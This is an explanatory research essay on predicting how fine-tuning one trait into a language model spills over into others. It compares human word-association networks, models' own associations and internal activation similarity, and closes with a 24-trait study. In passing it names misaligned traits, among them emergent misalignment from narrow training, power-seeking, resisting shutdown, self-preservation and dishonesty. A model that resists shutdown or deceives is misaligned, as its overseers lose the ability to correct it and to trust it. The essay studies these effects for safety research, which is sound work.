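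Priming shows that activation spreads in people for a second or so, not that a lasting change in one trait will spread to another. Reading the word "flattery" may help someone recognise the word "dishonest", but it doesn't make them lie. Collins and Loftus's theory doesn't describe fine-tuning either. A forecaster uses the theory's arithmetic and assumes that the traits people connect in their minds are also connected in what they write, and therefore in a model trained on their writing.

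### The random-walk formula

The usual way to calculate spreading activation from free-association norms is a random walk:

G = αP + α²P² + α³P³ + ...

P is the table of association strengths, with a row for each cue and a column for each response. Each row adds up to 1. Multiplying the table by itself gives P², which holds the probability of getting from one word to another in exactly two steps, and P³ holds the probabilities for three steps. α (alpha), between 0 and 1, is the fraction of activation that remains after each step. G is the resulting table of scores. De Deyne, Perfors and Navarro also include a term for zero steps, but it only affects a word's score with itself.

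A random walk starts at "warm" and moves from word to word, choosing each link with a probability equal to its strength. Before every step, the walk has a 1 − α chance of ending. The score in G for "warm" and another word is the average number of times the walk visits that other word. *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments with Distributional Models* (2017), a short version of the 2016 paper, uses α = 0.75, which gives an average walk of three steps.

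Because each row of P adds up to 1, a word with many associates sends only a little activation to each. Human memory seems to work similarly. Anderson (1983) reports that when many paths fan out from a node, less activation goes down each one and retrieval takes longer.

Here is an example with invented strengths. The link from "warm" to "flattering" is 0.20, the link from "flattering" to "dishonest" is 0.30, and the link from "warm" to "dishonest" is 0.02. There are no other links among the three words, and the remaining responses lead elsewhere and never come back. With α = 0.75, "dishonest" receives activation from "warm" by two routes:

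- directly: 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.015
- through "flattering": 0.75² × 0.20 × 0.30 ≈ 0.034

The total is about 0.049, and more than two thirds of it comes from the indirect route. The network predicts that training for warmth will have some effect on dishonesty, even though hardly anyone in this example thinks of dishonesty on hearing "warm". The score for "flattering" is higher, at 0.15.

The choice of α can change the ranking. Suppose "warm" also has a link of 0.05 to "gullible", which has no other links. With α = 0.75, "gullible" scores 0.0375 and ranks below "dishonest". The two tie at α = 0.5, and "gullible" ranks higher at smaller values because a small α favours direct links. Psychologists chose 0.75 for a different purpose, so a forecaster who uses it is not tuning α to the results.

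### How well the formula predicts human judgments

Spreading activation finds many sensible connections that people don't mention. In De Deyne and colleagues' 2016 paper, people gave 92 different responses to "tiger", and the walk added more than 550 other words, including "zebra", "claws" and "carnivore".

The 2017 version compares the method with human judgments of how related or similar words are. Across eight datasets, the random walk had an average correlation of 0.82 with them. A simpler measure, which compares two words' lists of responses without following any further links, reached 0.78. Word2vec, an older method that learns the meanings of words from text, reached 0.69.

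Following further links helped most where words had little in common. In one task, people saw three nearly unrelated words, such as "cloud", "tennis" and "surgeon", and picked the two that were most related. The random walk correlated 0.74 with their choices, compared with 0.62 for the simpler measure. The task is meaningful because people tend to agree about such faint connections. In *Strong structure in weak semantic similarity* (De Deyne, Navarro and colleagues, 2012), 69 Dutch-speaking students judged 100 similar triples. The most popular pair typically got two thirds of the votes, compared with about a third if the students had chosen at random.

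These results support using long chains of associations, with two reservations. The first is that long walks tend to end at popular words wherever they start. "Money", "food" and "water" are among the most common responses in the English norms, so they score high from almost any cue. In a spillover forecast, a popular trait word would likewise score high in every row. This would look like a forecast of drift, but there's no obvious reason why fine-tuning should easily change a trait just because people often say the word for it.

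De Deyne and colleagues correct for a response's popularity by dividing the strength of each link to it by its average strength across all cues. They then take the base-2 logarithm and set negative values to zero. Suppose "money" and "selfish" each make up 8% of the responses to "greedy", but "money" makes up 1% of responses to all cues and "selfish" only 0.01%. The corrected weights are log₂(8) = 3 for "money" and log₂(800) ≈ 9.6 for "selfish". The 2016 paper applies the correction after the walk and the 2019 paper applies it before, so a forecaster has to choose when to apply it.

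The other reservation is that De Deyne and colleagues' final scores forecast equal spillover in both directions. Each score is the cosine similarity of two words' rows in the corrected G, so the score for "warm" and "flattering" is the same in either order. This is reasonable for measuring similarity, but a forecaster who wants different numbers for the two directions has to use G itself, and the correlations with human judgments don't show how good those numbers are.

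### From scores to a spillover forecast

The forecaster would first choose a cue word for each trait on the list. To predict the side effects of training one trait, they would start the walk at that trait's word and rank the other traits by their scores. They would repeat this for every trait and publish the rankings. Someone would then fine-tune a model on each trait, measure the spillover matrix, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the predicted rankings and the measured spillover.

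No published study seems to have done this, so the table below shows what a result might look like for the three words in the example. The scores are calculated from the invented strengths, and the measured changes are also invented.

| Trained trait → measured trait | Network score | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery → dishonesty | 0.225 | +16 |
| Warmth → flattery | 0.150 | +12 |
| Warmth → dishonesty | 0.049 | +5 |
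| Flattery → warmth | 0 | +9 |
| Dishonesty → flattery | 0 | +3 |
| Dishonesty → warmth | 0 | −8 |

If the three zeros share an average rank, the Spearman correlation is 0.82, but the forecast gives the same score to a rise of 9 points and a fall of 8.

A real test would need more traits and several comparisons. The forecast should beat drift. It should also beat a version that uses only direct links, since otherwise the random walk adds nothing. It would also help to shuffle the trait names in the network's forecast many times and see how often a shuffled forecast does as well as the real one. Shuffling whole traits is better than shuffling single cells, because the cells in a row are not independent.

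### Opposites

People often answer a word with its opposite, such as "good" with "bad". De Deyne and colleagues used "cold" and "hot" as an example of a related pair when they explained the task to the students in the 2012 study. Links between opposites are a serious problem for forecasting. "Honest" and "dishonest" are likely to be strongly linked, so the network would predict that honesty training has a large effect on dishonesty. The training would probably reduce dishonesty a lot, but the strength of the link doesn't show whether the effect is a rise or a fall.

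The formula can't predict a fall, because every number in P is zero or more and so is every score in G. Longer paths make this problem worse. "Good" and "bad" are both among the ten responses that people give to the widest range of English cues, so many walks will pass through them, and a walk that starts at a kind trait can easily cross to a cruel one.

The simplest solution is to forecast only the size of each change, not its sign. The forecaster would rank the cells by how far the trait moved in either direction. This would still help a developer choose which traits to test if there is time for only five of the 24, but it wouldn't show whether a model is likely to become safer or more dangerous.

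Pleasantness ratings could supply the sign. If people rate both traits as pleasant, or both as unpleasant, the forecaster predicts a rise, and otherwise a fall:

forecast(A→B) = v(A) × v(B) × G(A→B)

Here v is +1 for a pleasant trait and −1 for an unpleasant one. The ratings might not require a separate survey. *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues, 2026) collected associations for 5,877 German cues and found that these associations could predict people's ratings of words.

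This rule correctly predicts that honesty training lowers dishonesty. It also fits emergent misalignment, where training on one bad behaviour brings out others. But it fails for warmth training. Because warmth is pleasant and dishonesty is unpleasant, the rule changes the example's forecast from +0.049 to −0.049, but in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, training for warmth brought out unpleasant traits. The rule would therefore predict the wrong sign for the side effects that developers are least likely to expect.

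The rule also largely restores the single hub, with pleasantness replacing closeness to the toxic persona. The network's links would then affect only the size of each change.

Signed links would be more flexible. Each link would be positive if the two traits tend to go together and negative if they exclude each other, and the signs would multiply along a path. Suppose "warm" leads to "cold" with −0.30 and "cold" leads to "honest" with +0.10, since people may think of blunt speakers as cold. With α = 0.75, this path contributes 0.75² × −0.30 × 0.10 ≈ −0.017, which on its own predicts that warmth training lowers honesty. But "warm" might also lead to "kind" with +0.25 and "kind" to "honest" with +0.15, which contributes about +0.021. The sum is about +0.004, and a few different answers from volunteers could make it negative.

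Free-association norms also don't include signs, so someone has to assign them. Researchers could ask people whether a warmer person is usually more or less honest. But they could just as well ask that question about every pair of traits in the matrix, which is 276 questions for 24 traits. The answers would be a forecast without a random walk.

### Traits are not single words

A cue word can bring up a different meaning from the one the forecast needs. "Warm" probably makes many people think of weather, blankets or soup. In the German study, the sample screen shows the cue "Kälte" (cold) with the answers "Nässe" (wetness) and "Winter". Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to write in a cold style, and associations with winter don't help forecast the effects of that training. "Insecure" is a poor cue for insecure code because it is likely to bring up anxious people well before software.

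The random walk can't use context to choose between meanings. Richie and colleagues explain that the next word in such a walk depends only on the current one, whereas studies of memory show that people are also influenced by the cue and their earlier answers. Someone who reaches "flattering" from "warm" is presumably thinking about how people talk to each other, but the walk may continue to "dress" because many people who see "flattering" by itself think of clothes.

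A forecaster could reduce this problem by using several words for each trait, such as "flattery", "praise" and "compliment", and averaging the scores for every pairing of one trait's words with the other's. Meanings that the words don't share would then count for less. The forecast would also be more stable, because it would rely on several hundred people's answers instead of 100.

If each of 24 traits has five plausible words, there are 5²⁴ (about 6 × 10¹⁶) ways to pick one word per trait. Some of those choices would match almost any spillover matrix quite well by luck. One safeguard would be to have people who haven't seen any results choose the words from the trait descriptions that the LLM judge uses.

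Some traits, such as "power-seeking" and "resists being shut down", have no good single word. As Richie and colleagues point out, a network built from existing norms has no row for a cue that nobody has tested, so it can't be used for these traits. But collecting new norms would take little effort. Getting 100 people to respond to each of 24 trait descriptions takes 2,400 trials, so 150 volunteers would be enough if each did 16 trials.

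Collecting answers to "resists being shut down" as a new cue would link the phrase to words such as "stubborn" or "survival". A walk could then start from the phrase but never reach it, because nobody spontaneously answers a cue with it. The network could therefore forecast what happens after training on that trait, but not which kinds of training increase it, and developers may care more about the second. Comparing the response lists of two descriptions avoids this problem, but makes every forecast the same in both directions.

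### Word associations and trait correlations

Correlations between personality traits are another possible predictor from human data, and they are easy to confuse with word associations. To measure them, psychologists give many people a questionnaire and check whether those who score high on one trait tend to score high on another. These correlations describe how people differ, whereas free-association norms describe which words come to mind, whether or not the traits those words name ever occur in the same person.

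Two words can be strongly associated even when the traits they name are negatively correlated. "Kind" and "cruel" may well bring each other to mind, but kind people are rarely cruel. Conversely, tidy people may tend to be punctual even if hardly anyone answers "tidy" with "punctual".

A correlation has a sign, so it can distinguish opposite traits from similar ones. Questionnaire items describe behaviour in whole sentences, which helps with traits that have no single word. But a correlation, like the cosine, is the same in both directions. Questionnaires also cover only traits that people have, so they provide no human correlations for a willingness to be shut down.

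Which of the two should work better depends on why spillover happens. If the persona account is right, the forecaster needs to know what else the character behind the training examples tends to do, and correlations across people come closer to answering that than word associations do. But a model's training data also includes fictional villains and unfair descriptions of real people, so the relevant correlations may be the ones writers believe in rather than the ones found in questionnaire data.

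Word associations are more likely to predict a side effect when a topic or symbol connects it to the training data. Betley and colleagues misaligned a model by training it on numbers such as 666. No personality questionnaire has an item about such numbers, but researchers could easily collect word associations for 666, and "evil" or "devil" would probably be among the first responses.

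## Human word associations compared with those of language models

Free-association norms record which words people connect. To predict how fine-tuning will change a language model, a forecaster can give the same cues to that model beforehand, without recruiting volunteers. Whether the model's answers improve the forecast depends on how much its associations differ from people's and on whether the answers reflect anything inside the model that fine-tuning could act on.

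### The same cues for people and models

Abramski and colleagues gave the cues from the Small World of Words to Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each prompt asked for the first three words that the model associated with the cue. They repeated every prompt 100 times to simulate the responses of 100 people.

For the 11,545 cues that remained after cleaning, people gave 116,640 different responses, Llama 105,367, Mistral 41,369 and Haiku only 15,275. Some of these were junk, such as "input" and "output", which Mistral often gave, presumably because of the prompt's layout. Before building the networks, the team therefore kept only words in WordNet, a dictionary database of English, and only links that came up at least twice.

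Each model's network contained most of the words in the human network but fewer than half of its links. Of the human links between shared words, Mistral's network lacked 69%, Llama's 70% and Haiku's 84%. Two groups of 100 people would also disagree about many weak links, so part of this gap is sampling noise.

Models can also lack some very strong human associations. Abramski, Lavorati and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Word Association Norms*, had earlier tried the same cues on Mistral alone. People most often answer "dog" with "cat", "man" with "woman", and "woman" with "man". None of these answers was among Mistral's ten most common for the same cue. If models generally skip words that contrast with the cue, the problem of opposites would affect their associations less. Three cues and one small model are weak evidence for this, though.

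The 2024 team also tried to make Mistral's responses vary more, as a group of people's would, by telling it to answer as particular participants, with their age, gender and so on. The number of different responses instead fell from 43,993 to 32,792.

### One typical answer in place of many

A language model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near 0, the model almost always picks the most probable word, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often. Abramski and colleagues did not report the temperature they used for the three models, which makes their counts of different responses hard to interpret.

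In *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) repeated the experiment at four temperatures with 490 of the cues. They used Mistral, Llama and a larger model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights, and looked only at first answers. For the cue "beach", people gave 30 different first answers, and 47% of people said "sand". At a temperature of 1, Mistral gave 17 different answers, Llama gave four, and Qwen answered "sand" all 100 times.

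The table shows averages over all 490 cues. Typicality measures how popular an answer is with people, in standard deviations above the average human answer to the same cue.

| Respondent | Different first answers per cue | Typicality |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38.4 | 1.67 |
| Mistral, temperature 1 | 14.5 | 1.50 |
| Mistral, temperature 2 | 33.8 | 0.63 |
| Llama, temperature 1 | 6.8 | 1.81 |
| Llama, temperature 2 | 27.5 | 1.00 |
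| Qwen, temperature 1 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| Qwen, temperature 2 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

No setting reproduced the mixture of answers that people give. A high temperature made Mistral's answers nearly as varied as people's, but many of the extra answers were rare among people. Qwen's answers were very typical but varied little, as if one person had answered the same question 100 times.

Such uniform answers are bad for a random walk. If "warm" leads to only one word, with a strength of 1, the walk can only move from "warm" to that word, and most of the 552 cells in a forecast for 24 traits will be zero. Asking for several words per prompt helps somewhat. With an open model, a forecaster could also read the probability of each possible answer directly instead of estimating it from repeated prompts, though this is harder for words that the model splits into several tokens.

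People and models are more alike in the kinds of words they give. In people and all three models, rare cues tend to bring up more common words, and very common cues bring up rarer ones. But the models are more likely than people to answer with common words. A typical answer from Qwen appeared nearly five times as often in Wikipedia as its cue, while people's answers were about as frequent as the cues. Changing the temperature made little difference.

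People and models both tend to respond to abstract cues with words more concrete than the cue. For the most abstract cues, people's responses shifted further in this direction than the models' did. Most trait words are abstract, so if this pattern holds for them, people's responses to "honest" will include more objects and places and fewer other traits than a model's. This is a small reason to use the model's associations rather than people's.

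Trait words also tend to be emotional. Vintar and Javoršek (2025), in *The truth is no diaper*, compared people's and language models' associations to emotionally loaded words and found a moderate overlap. The models' answers were more predictable and tended to amplify the emotion in the cue. In a spillover forecast, this could link "cruel" to everything bad and "kind" to everything good, which would bring back the single hub.

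People's associations also indicate more reliably than models' associations whether a word is pleasant. According to *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), both predicted independent ratings of words' emotional meaning and concreteness, but human associations did so better on every dimension. A forecaster who uses pleasantness to predict whether a trait will rise or fall should therefore probably estimate pleasantness from human norms.

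Newer and larger models still differ from people in their word associations. *Which Model Mimics Human Mental Lexicon Better?* (Song, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used five association tasks to compare GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 with older word vectors, which represent each word by a fixed list of numbers. No system matched people on all five tasks.

The language models were best at producing the word people most often give, but they had no such advantage at picking the two most related words out of three. On that task, GPT-4.1 did about as well as the best of the older vectors, and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 did worse. Forecasting spillover is more like the second task, since the traits are given and the forecaster must compare weak connections between them.

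### Spreading activation in a model's network

Networks with few links in common can still give similar results once activation spreads through them, because activation can often reach the same word by another path when a link is missing. Rodriguez and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Xiao and others built networks from the answers of GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Random-walk scores from these networks matched human judgments of relatedness nearly as well as scores from a network built from people's answers.

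Abramski and colleagues tested their networks against semantic priming, in which people recognise a word faster after a related one. They took 50 target words from a reaction-time experiment, each with a related and an unrelated first word, such as "pickle" and "cane" for "dill". They activated each first word in the network, let the activation spread, and measured how much reached the target. People had responded faster to targets that received more activation. The correlation between activation and reaction time was −0.63 for the human network and ranged from −0.61 to −0.66 for the three models' networks.

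This was an easy test, because people had been much faster after the related word in all 50 cases. It only required distinguishing related words from unrelated ones, and all four networks did so almost perfectly. Their effect sizes ranged from 0.859 to 0.870, the maximum possible with 50 targets. The result shows that the models' networks are sensible, but not which of them is closest to people.

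Kinney used a harder test, with 423,889 trials, and collected the associations differently. For each word in the experiment, Kinney gave Gemini a list of all the others and asked it to name the related ones and state each relation. For "abdomen", the model might answer that it is part of the body. Such answers are closer to considered judgments than to the first word that comes to mind.

Gemini 1.5 Flash, the smaller of the two Gemini versions, built dense networks in which the most distant connected words were four or five steps apart. The larger version, 1.5 Pro, built sparse networks with distances of up to ten steps and left some words disconnected. About a quarter of the links Flash proposed wrongly included a word that wasn't on the list, compared with 6% for Pro. Even so, the network that best predicted reaction times came from Flash, and the worst came from Pro. Each standard deviation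 of extra distance slowed people about 40% more in the best network than in the worst.

Together with Qwen's repetitive answers, this suggests that a more capable model won't necessarily produce better associations. The larger models in both studies gave fewer weak links. Kinney did not compare his networks with ones built from people's answers, so it is unclear which would predict the reaction times better.

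The experiment by Abramski and colleagues on gender stereotypes comes closest to a trait forecast because its targets were trait words. They activated five female words, such as "mother", and five male words, such as "father". They then measured how much activation reached 25 adjectives from the female stereotype, including "warm", "honest" and "submissive", and 25 from the male one, including "hostile", "reckless" and "dominant".

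| Network | Stereotype effect, female adjectives | Stereotype effect, male adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Mistral | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Llama | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Haiku | 0.67 | 0.41 |

An effect of 0 would mean no stereotype. All four networks contained both stereotypes, but in very different proportions. Activation levels in the human network and a model's network had a Spearman correlation between 0.63 and 0.67 in five of the six comparisons, and 0.33 for Llama on the female adjectives. If this is typical of trait words, replacing human norms with a model's associations would noticeably change a spillover forecast, by an amount that depends on the model.

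In the 2024 study, the researchers concluded from Mistral's direct answers that it was more stereotyped than people. Its most common answers to "woman" included "makeup", "fashion" and "dress", whereas people mostly gave words such as "girl" and "mother". After activation spreads, though, Mistral's network looks less stereotyped than the human one. The two tests used different words, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a forecaster should expect the result to depend on whether the calculation stops at direct links.

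### Stated associations and hidden layers

A model's answer to a cue word may be a poor guide to how it represents the word internally. Researchers can check this directly in an open model, but not in people. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) did so for eight models with 7 to 14 billion weights, using 5,000 common English nouns.

The researchers gave each model two tasks. For free association, the model produced five words per cue, and the researchers ran each cue 126 times to get 630 answers. For forced choice, the model was given a cue and 16 other nouns from the list and had to pick the two most related to the cue. Each cue went through 313 of these rounds, enough to pair it with all 4,999 other nouns. Together, the two tasks took more than 17.5 million trials.

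The team then calculated how similar each pair of cues was by comparing the answers given to them. For example, if "dog" brings up fur, leash, bark, pet and vet, and "cat" brings up fur, purr, milk, pet and mouse, the lists share two words out of five, so their cosine similarity is 2/5 = 0.4. The real calculation uses the counts from all the runs and gives less weight to answers that many cues bring up.

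The internal measure compares the model's activations as it reads each cue word. At each layer, the team subtracted the average activation over all words, then took the cosine similarity between the activations for two words. Without the subtraction, almost any two words can look similar, because activations in these models tend to point in roughly the same direction.

Activations depend on the surrounding text, so the team tried four contexts: an average over 50 ordinary sentences containing the word, a question about the word's meaning, and the instructions for each of the two tasks.

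Each pair of nouns had two similarity scores, one from the model's answers and one from its activations. The team sampled 500,000 pairs and calculated the correlation between the two scores for each layer. The table shows the correlations averaged over models and layers.

| Source of the similarity scores | Correlation with activations, ordinary sentences | Correlation with activations, task instructions |
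|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Free association | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| FastText, an older set of word vectors | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Average of the other seven models' activations | 0.57 | 0.80 |

A model's own free associations were thus no better a guide to its activations than FastText, which has no connection to these models. Free association scored no higher than 0.29 in any layer of any model, while forced choice reached 0.63 in one layer of Gemma 2.

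The models differed a good deal. Averaged over layers, forced choice ranged from 0.08 for Qwen2.5 on ordinary sentences to 0.55 for Gemma 2 on the forced-choice instructions. With the task instructions as context, the match was closest in layers 10 and 11. With ordinary sentences it peaked at layer 42, but that peak comes from Gemma 2 alone, the only one of the eight models with that many layers.

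Schiekiera and colleagues think free association does badly because it constrains the model's answers so little. Most pairs of cues share few answers, so their similarity scores are close to zero and contain little information. Forced choice makes the model compare each cue with every other noun, including ones it would never produce in free association.

Free association does much better on the closest neighbours. The team listed the five nearest words to each cue according to the activations, then checked how many were also among the five nearest according to the answers. The overlap was 18% for free association and 20% for forced choice, compared with about 0.1% by chance. For the 200 nearest words, the overlap for forced choice rose to 28%, while free association did best with five. Free association seems to capture mainly the strongest connections.

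A random walk might recover some of those weak connections, as it did with people's associations. Schiekiera and colleagues compared lists of answers without using a random walk. Compressing the table of free associations to bring out its shared patterns improved the match with the activations. The figure of 0.20 may therefore understate what a network built from the same answers could achieve.

The last row of the table, perhaps the most useful for a forecaster, shows that other models' activations predicted a model's internal similarities far better than the model's own answers did. In a further test on held-out words, those activations and two older sources of word vectors together explained 57% of the variation in a model's internal similarities. Adding the model's own answers from both tasks raised this only to 59%, and free association accounted for almost none of the increase.

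Activations from an open model might therefore predict a closed model's side effects better than associations obtained by asking the closed model. This assumes that large closed models resemble small open ones as closely as the eight small ones resemble each other, and that results for nouns carry over to traits, many of which are adjectives or phrases.

### Moving a word along a scale

These comparisons are correlations, so they don't show that changing one thing inside a model changes another. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) tested whether it does for the meanings of single words. They used the embedding table, which lists the numbers that represent each word before the first layer processes it. The table is part of the model's weights, so these numbers don't depend on context.

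The researchers started from a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated words on scales such as kind–cruel, foolish–wise and soft–hard. About 24 people rated each word on each scale, and the researchers used 301 words and 28 scales. To find the matching direction in a model, they took ten pairs of opposites for each scale. They subtracted the vector for one word in each pair from the vector for its opposite, rescaled the ten differences to the same length, and averaged them. A word's position on the scale is the cosine between its vector and that direction.

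In Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion weights, these positions correlated with people's ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Llama and Qwen models showed similar but somewhat weaker patterns.

The relations between scales matter more for forecasting. People tend to call the same things soft and kind, for example. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the correlations between scales closely followed those in the survey, with an agreement of 0.82 for the surveyed words and 0.73 for the model's whole vocabulary. The cosines between the scales' directions correlated at 0.76 with the survey's pattern. This overlap between directions appears to carry meaning, because removing it with a published method reduced the match between word positions and human ratings by about 20%.

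Next, the researchers shifted the vectors of individual words. For example, they moved the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful" by 35% of its length, then restored its original length. This made the model more likely to answer "kind" when asked whether it associated winter more with "kind" or "cruel". Across all pairs of scales, the size of these side effects was proportional to the cosine between the two scales' directions. In the smallest model, the most closely aligned scales shifted each other's ratings by about 10 percentage points. The effects were smaller in the two larger models but were also proportional to the cosine.

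Part of this follows from geometry. Moving a word by 0.35 along one direction also moves it along any other direction by 0.35 times the cosine between the two, which is about 0.105 for a cosine of 0.3 and 0.018 for a cosine of 0.05. But the shift may not persist through all the later layers and appear in the model's answer.

This experiment has the same form as a spillover forecast. The researchers changed one property, measured 27 others, and predicted the changes from a similarity they could calculate beforehand. The method also handles opposites better than a network does. It treats "kind" and "cruel" as two ends of one direction, while a network would treat them as two closely linked nodes. Because the cosine between two directions can be negative, the method can predict whether a property will increase or decrease.

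Forecasts from these directions may still be wrong about whether a trait will rise or fall in the cases where developers most need them. Three dimensions captured 40 to 55% of the variation across the 28 scales, and the most important one ran from bad to good. The forecasts will therefore tend to show pleasant traits rising together, a pattern that does not hold for warmth training. Like the cosine scores for word associations, they also predict the same effect of a first trait on a second as of the second on the first.

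The experiment made the model rate the word "winter" as kinder without changing the model's own character. Similarity is a much poorer predictor when researchers steer a model's behaviour instead of its word ratings.

### Three different predictors

Human word-association norms, a model's stated associations and its internal similarities can each be used to forecast the side effects of narrow fine-tuning, but they differ in what they require and what they can represent.

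| Predictor | What it requires | Can it differ by direction? | Can it forecast a fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human free-association norms | Volunteers | Yes | No |
| The model's stated associations | Permission to prompt the model | Yes | No |
| Cosine between internal directions | Access to the model's weights or activations | No | Yes |

We can infer little about how human norms correlate with internal similarity from how each correlates with a model's stated associations. Suppose those correlations are 0.65 for human norms and 0.20 for internal similarity. Both are close to figures above, although those come from different words and methods. Even if both correlations were measured on the same pairs of traits, the correlation between human norms and internal similarity could be anywhere from about −0.6 to about 0.9. The results from Kozlowski and colleagues make a high value more plausible,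 but they compared a model with people's ratings on scales, not with free associations.

The results also suggest using forced choice instead of free association. A forecaster could show the model, or a person, "flattery" together with other traits from the list and ask which two are most related to it. Forced choice tracked activations more than twice as well as free association did. It also works for phrases such as "resists being shut down", which a walk through free associations cannot reach. The answers could still differ by direction, since a model might pick dishonesty for flattery more often than flattery for dishonesty.

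Even if a model's word associations matched people's perfectly, its behaviour might not follow those associations. A model may connect "flattering" with "dishonest" because people do so in many of the texts it was trained on, but stay honest after training that makes it more flattering. The connection is part of what the model has learned about how people talk, and fine-tuning can change how the assistant acts without changing that knowledge. Likewise, the stereotypes in Haiku's network don't show that Haiku gives men and women different advice.

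Fine-tuning a model for one trait can also change another, even when the words for the two traits have no obvious connection. For example, training models to be warmer made them less accurate, but few people would answer "warm" with "inaccurate" in a word association task.

None of these studies of words measured a trait before and after fine-tuning. To compare the three predictors properly, researchers would calculate them all for the same traits and score them against one spillover matrix from the same model. If human norms predicted spillover as well as the model's own associations, researchers would have little reason to collect new associations for every model. If internal similarity predicted it best, it would make sense to replace the directions for words with directions taken from models fine-tuned on the traits.

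## A test on 24 traits, with human personality as one predictor

Hunter and colleagues scored several predictors against the same measured spillover from trait training, which the studies of words didn't do. None of the predictors used word associations, but one used how traits go together in people. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing whether human data can predict the side effects of fine-tuning.

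### The experiment

Some of the 24 traits are kind or principled, such as cooperation, care for animals and "honest-humble". Others are harmful or selfish, such as narcissism, spitefulness, power-seeking and willingness to help with harmful requests. Most of the rest concern how a model reasons or describes itself, such as how certain it sounds and whether it claims to be sentient.

The team tried to raise each trait in three models. Qwen3.5-9B is an assistant with 9 billion weights, Qwen3.5-9B-Base is the raw text predictor behind it, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B is a much larger assistant from Nvidia. They used four methods:

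- a system prompt, which is a standing instruction to show the trait
- eight sample answers placed in the prompt
- fine-tuning on 50 sample answers
- reinforcement learning, with the judge's score for the trait as the reward

The first two methods leave the model's weights unchanged. The team tried ten combinations of model and method on each of the 24 traits, for a total of 240 runs.

A question written to test one trait can easily test another too. For example, asking a model whether to admit a mistake to a customer could reveal honesty, cooperation or care for the customer. If the questions for two traits overlap like this, the traits will seem linked even if they are separate in the model. The team therefore wrote a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to each question and scored both on every other trait. They removed questions whose two answers differed clearly on more than one unintended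 trait, had a model rewrite them, and generated new questions to fill the gaps. This left 3,683 questions, at least 100 per trait.

The filtering didn't solve the same problem in the training answers, most of which came from Claude Sonnet 4.6. An answer written to sound narcissistic often sounds confident too. Hunter and colleagues concede that they can't cleanly separate spillover caused by these mixed cues from spillover caused by the model's own links between traits. An association network could at best predict only the second kind.

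Before taking the log-odds, the team converted each judge score s into (s + 0.5)/101, which avoids infinite values at 0 and 100. If every score for a trait rises from 50 to 80, the log-odds rise from 0 to ln(80.5/20.5) ≈ 1.37. Dividing by the trait's spread, say 2, gives a spillover of about +0.68. All changes below are in these units.

The team dropped 24 of the 240 runs, ten of them fine-tuning runs, because the trained trait moved by less than 0.2. Fine-tuning failed to raise agreeableness, care for users or care for animals in either of the two finished assistants, probably because both already scored high on these traits. The results therefore provide little evidence about making a finished assistant kinder, which is roughly what Ibrahim and colleagues did when they trained models to be warm.

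Where the training worked, the average side effect was about a quarter the size of the intended change. Stronger training effects came with larger side effects (correlation 0.45).

### Turning human personality into a forecast

Psychologists most often describe personality with the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. A rival system, HEXACO, adds honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. Other researchers study the Dark Triad of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people strategically), or the Dark Tetrad, which adds sadism.

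These systems overlap a good deal. Denissen, Soto and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating prosocial vs. antisocial trait content in Big Five measurement*, tried to add a separate honesty-humility scale to a Big Five questionnaire. They couldn't keep it distinct from agreeableness, and concluded that honesty-humility and the dark traits can be treated as opposite ends of one part of agreeableness. *The Light vs. Dark Triad of Personality* reports large correlations with the Dark Triad, −0.73 for honesty-humility and −0.52 for agreeableness.

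If language models learned these patterns from human writing, training a model to be honest and humble should make it less narcissistic. To extend this prediction to all 24 traits, Hunter and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a written specification that matched the models' traits with the nearest human ones. Some matches are loose. For power-seeking, the specification cites research on social dominance orientation, which is a preference for some groups to rank above others rather than a desire for personal power.

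The specification also lists pairs of traits with the human correlation expected for each, in three tiers from strongest to weakest. The list covers only 27 of the 276 possible pairs among the 24 traits, so Claude had to fill in the rest of the matrix.

It did so by giving each trait a loading, or score, on six broad factors: darkness (low honesty-humility), rule-following, neuroticism, openness, agreeableness and self-enhancement. The forecast for a cell is then

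forecast(A→B) = 0.8 × cos(ℓ_A, ℓ_B) × r_A × r_B

ℓ_A is the list of six loadings for trait A, and the cosine measures how similar the two traits' lists are, from −1 to 1. The r values are reliability weights, which Claude set below 1 for five traits with weak human counterparts: claiming sentience, self-preservation, utilitarian ethics, care for aesthetics, and flattery.

The paper doesn't include the loadings, so the following example cell uses invented ones, based on the assumption that flattery is partly manipulative and partly a way of getting along with people.

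| Factor | Flattery | Honest-humble |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Rule-following | 0 | 0.6 |
| Neuroticism | 0 | 0 |
| Openness | 0 | 0 |
| Agreeableness | 0.8 | 0 |
| Self-enhancement | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the two columns row by row and adding the results gives 0.6 × −0.8 = −0.48. Both lists have length 1, so this is also the cosine. With an invented reliability weight of 0.7 for flattery and 1 for honest-humble, the forecast is 0.8 × −0.48 × 0.7 × 1 ≈ −0.27, so training the model to flatter should make it somewhat less honest and humble. The forecast for flattery is the same when the model is trained to be honest and humble. For training that lowers flattery, Claude flipped the sign, which gives +0.27.

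One real cell is the forecast that honest-humble training lowers narcissism by 0.60. Neither trait is among the five with reduced weights, so the cosine must be about −0.75. The human correlation cited in the specification is only about −0.40, so the forecast differs noticeably from the human data even for a pair that psychologists have studied heavily.

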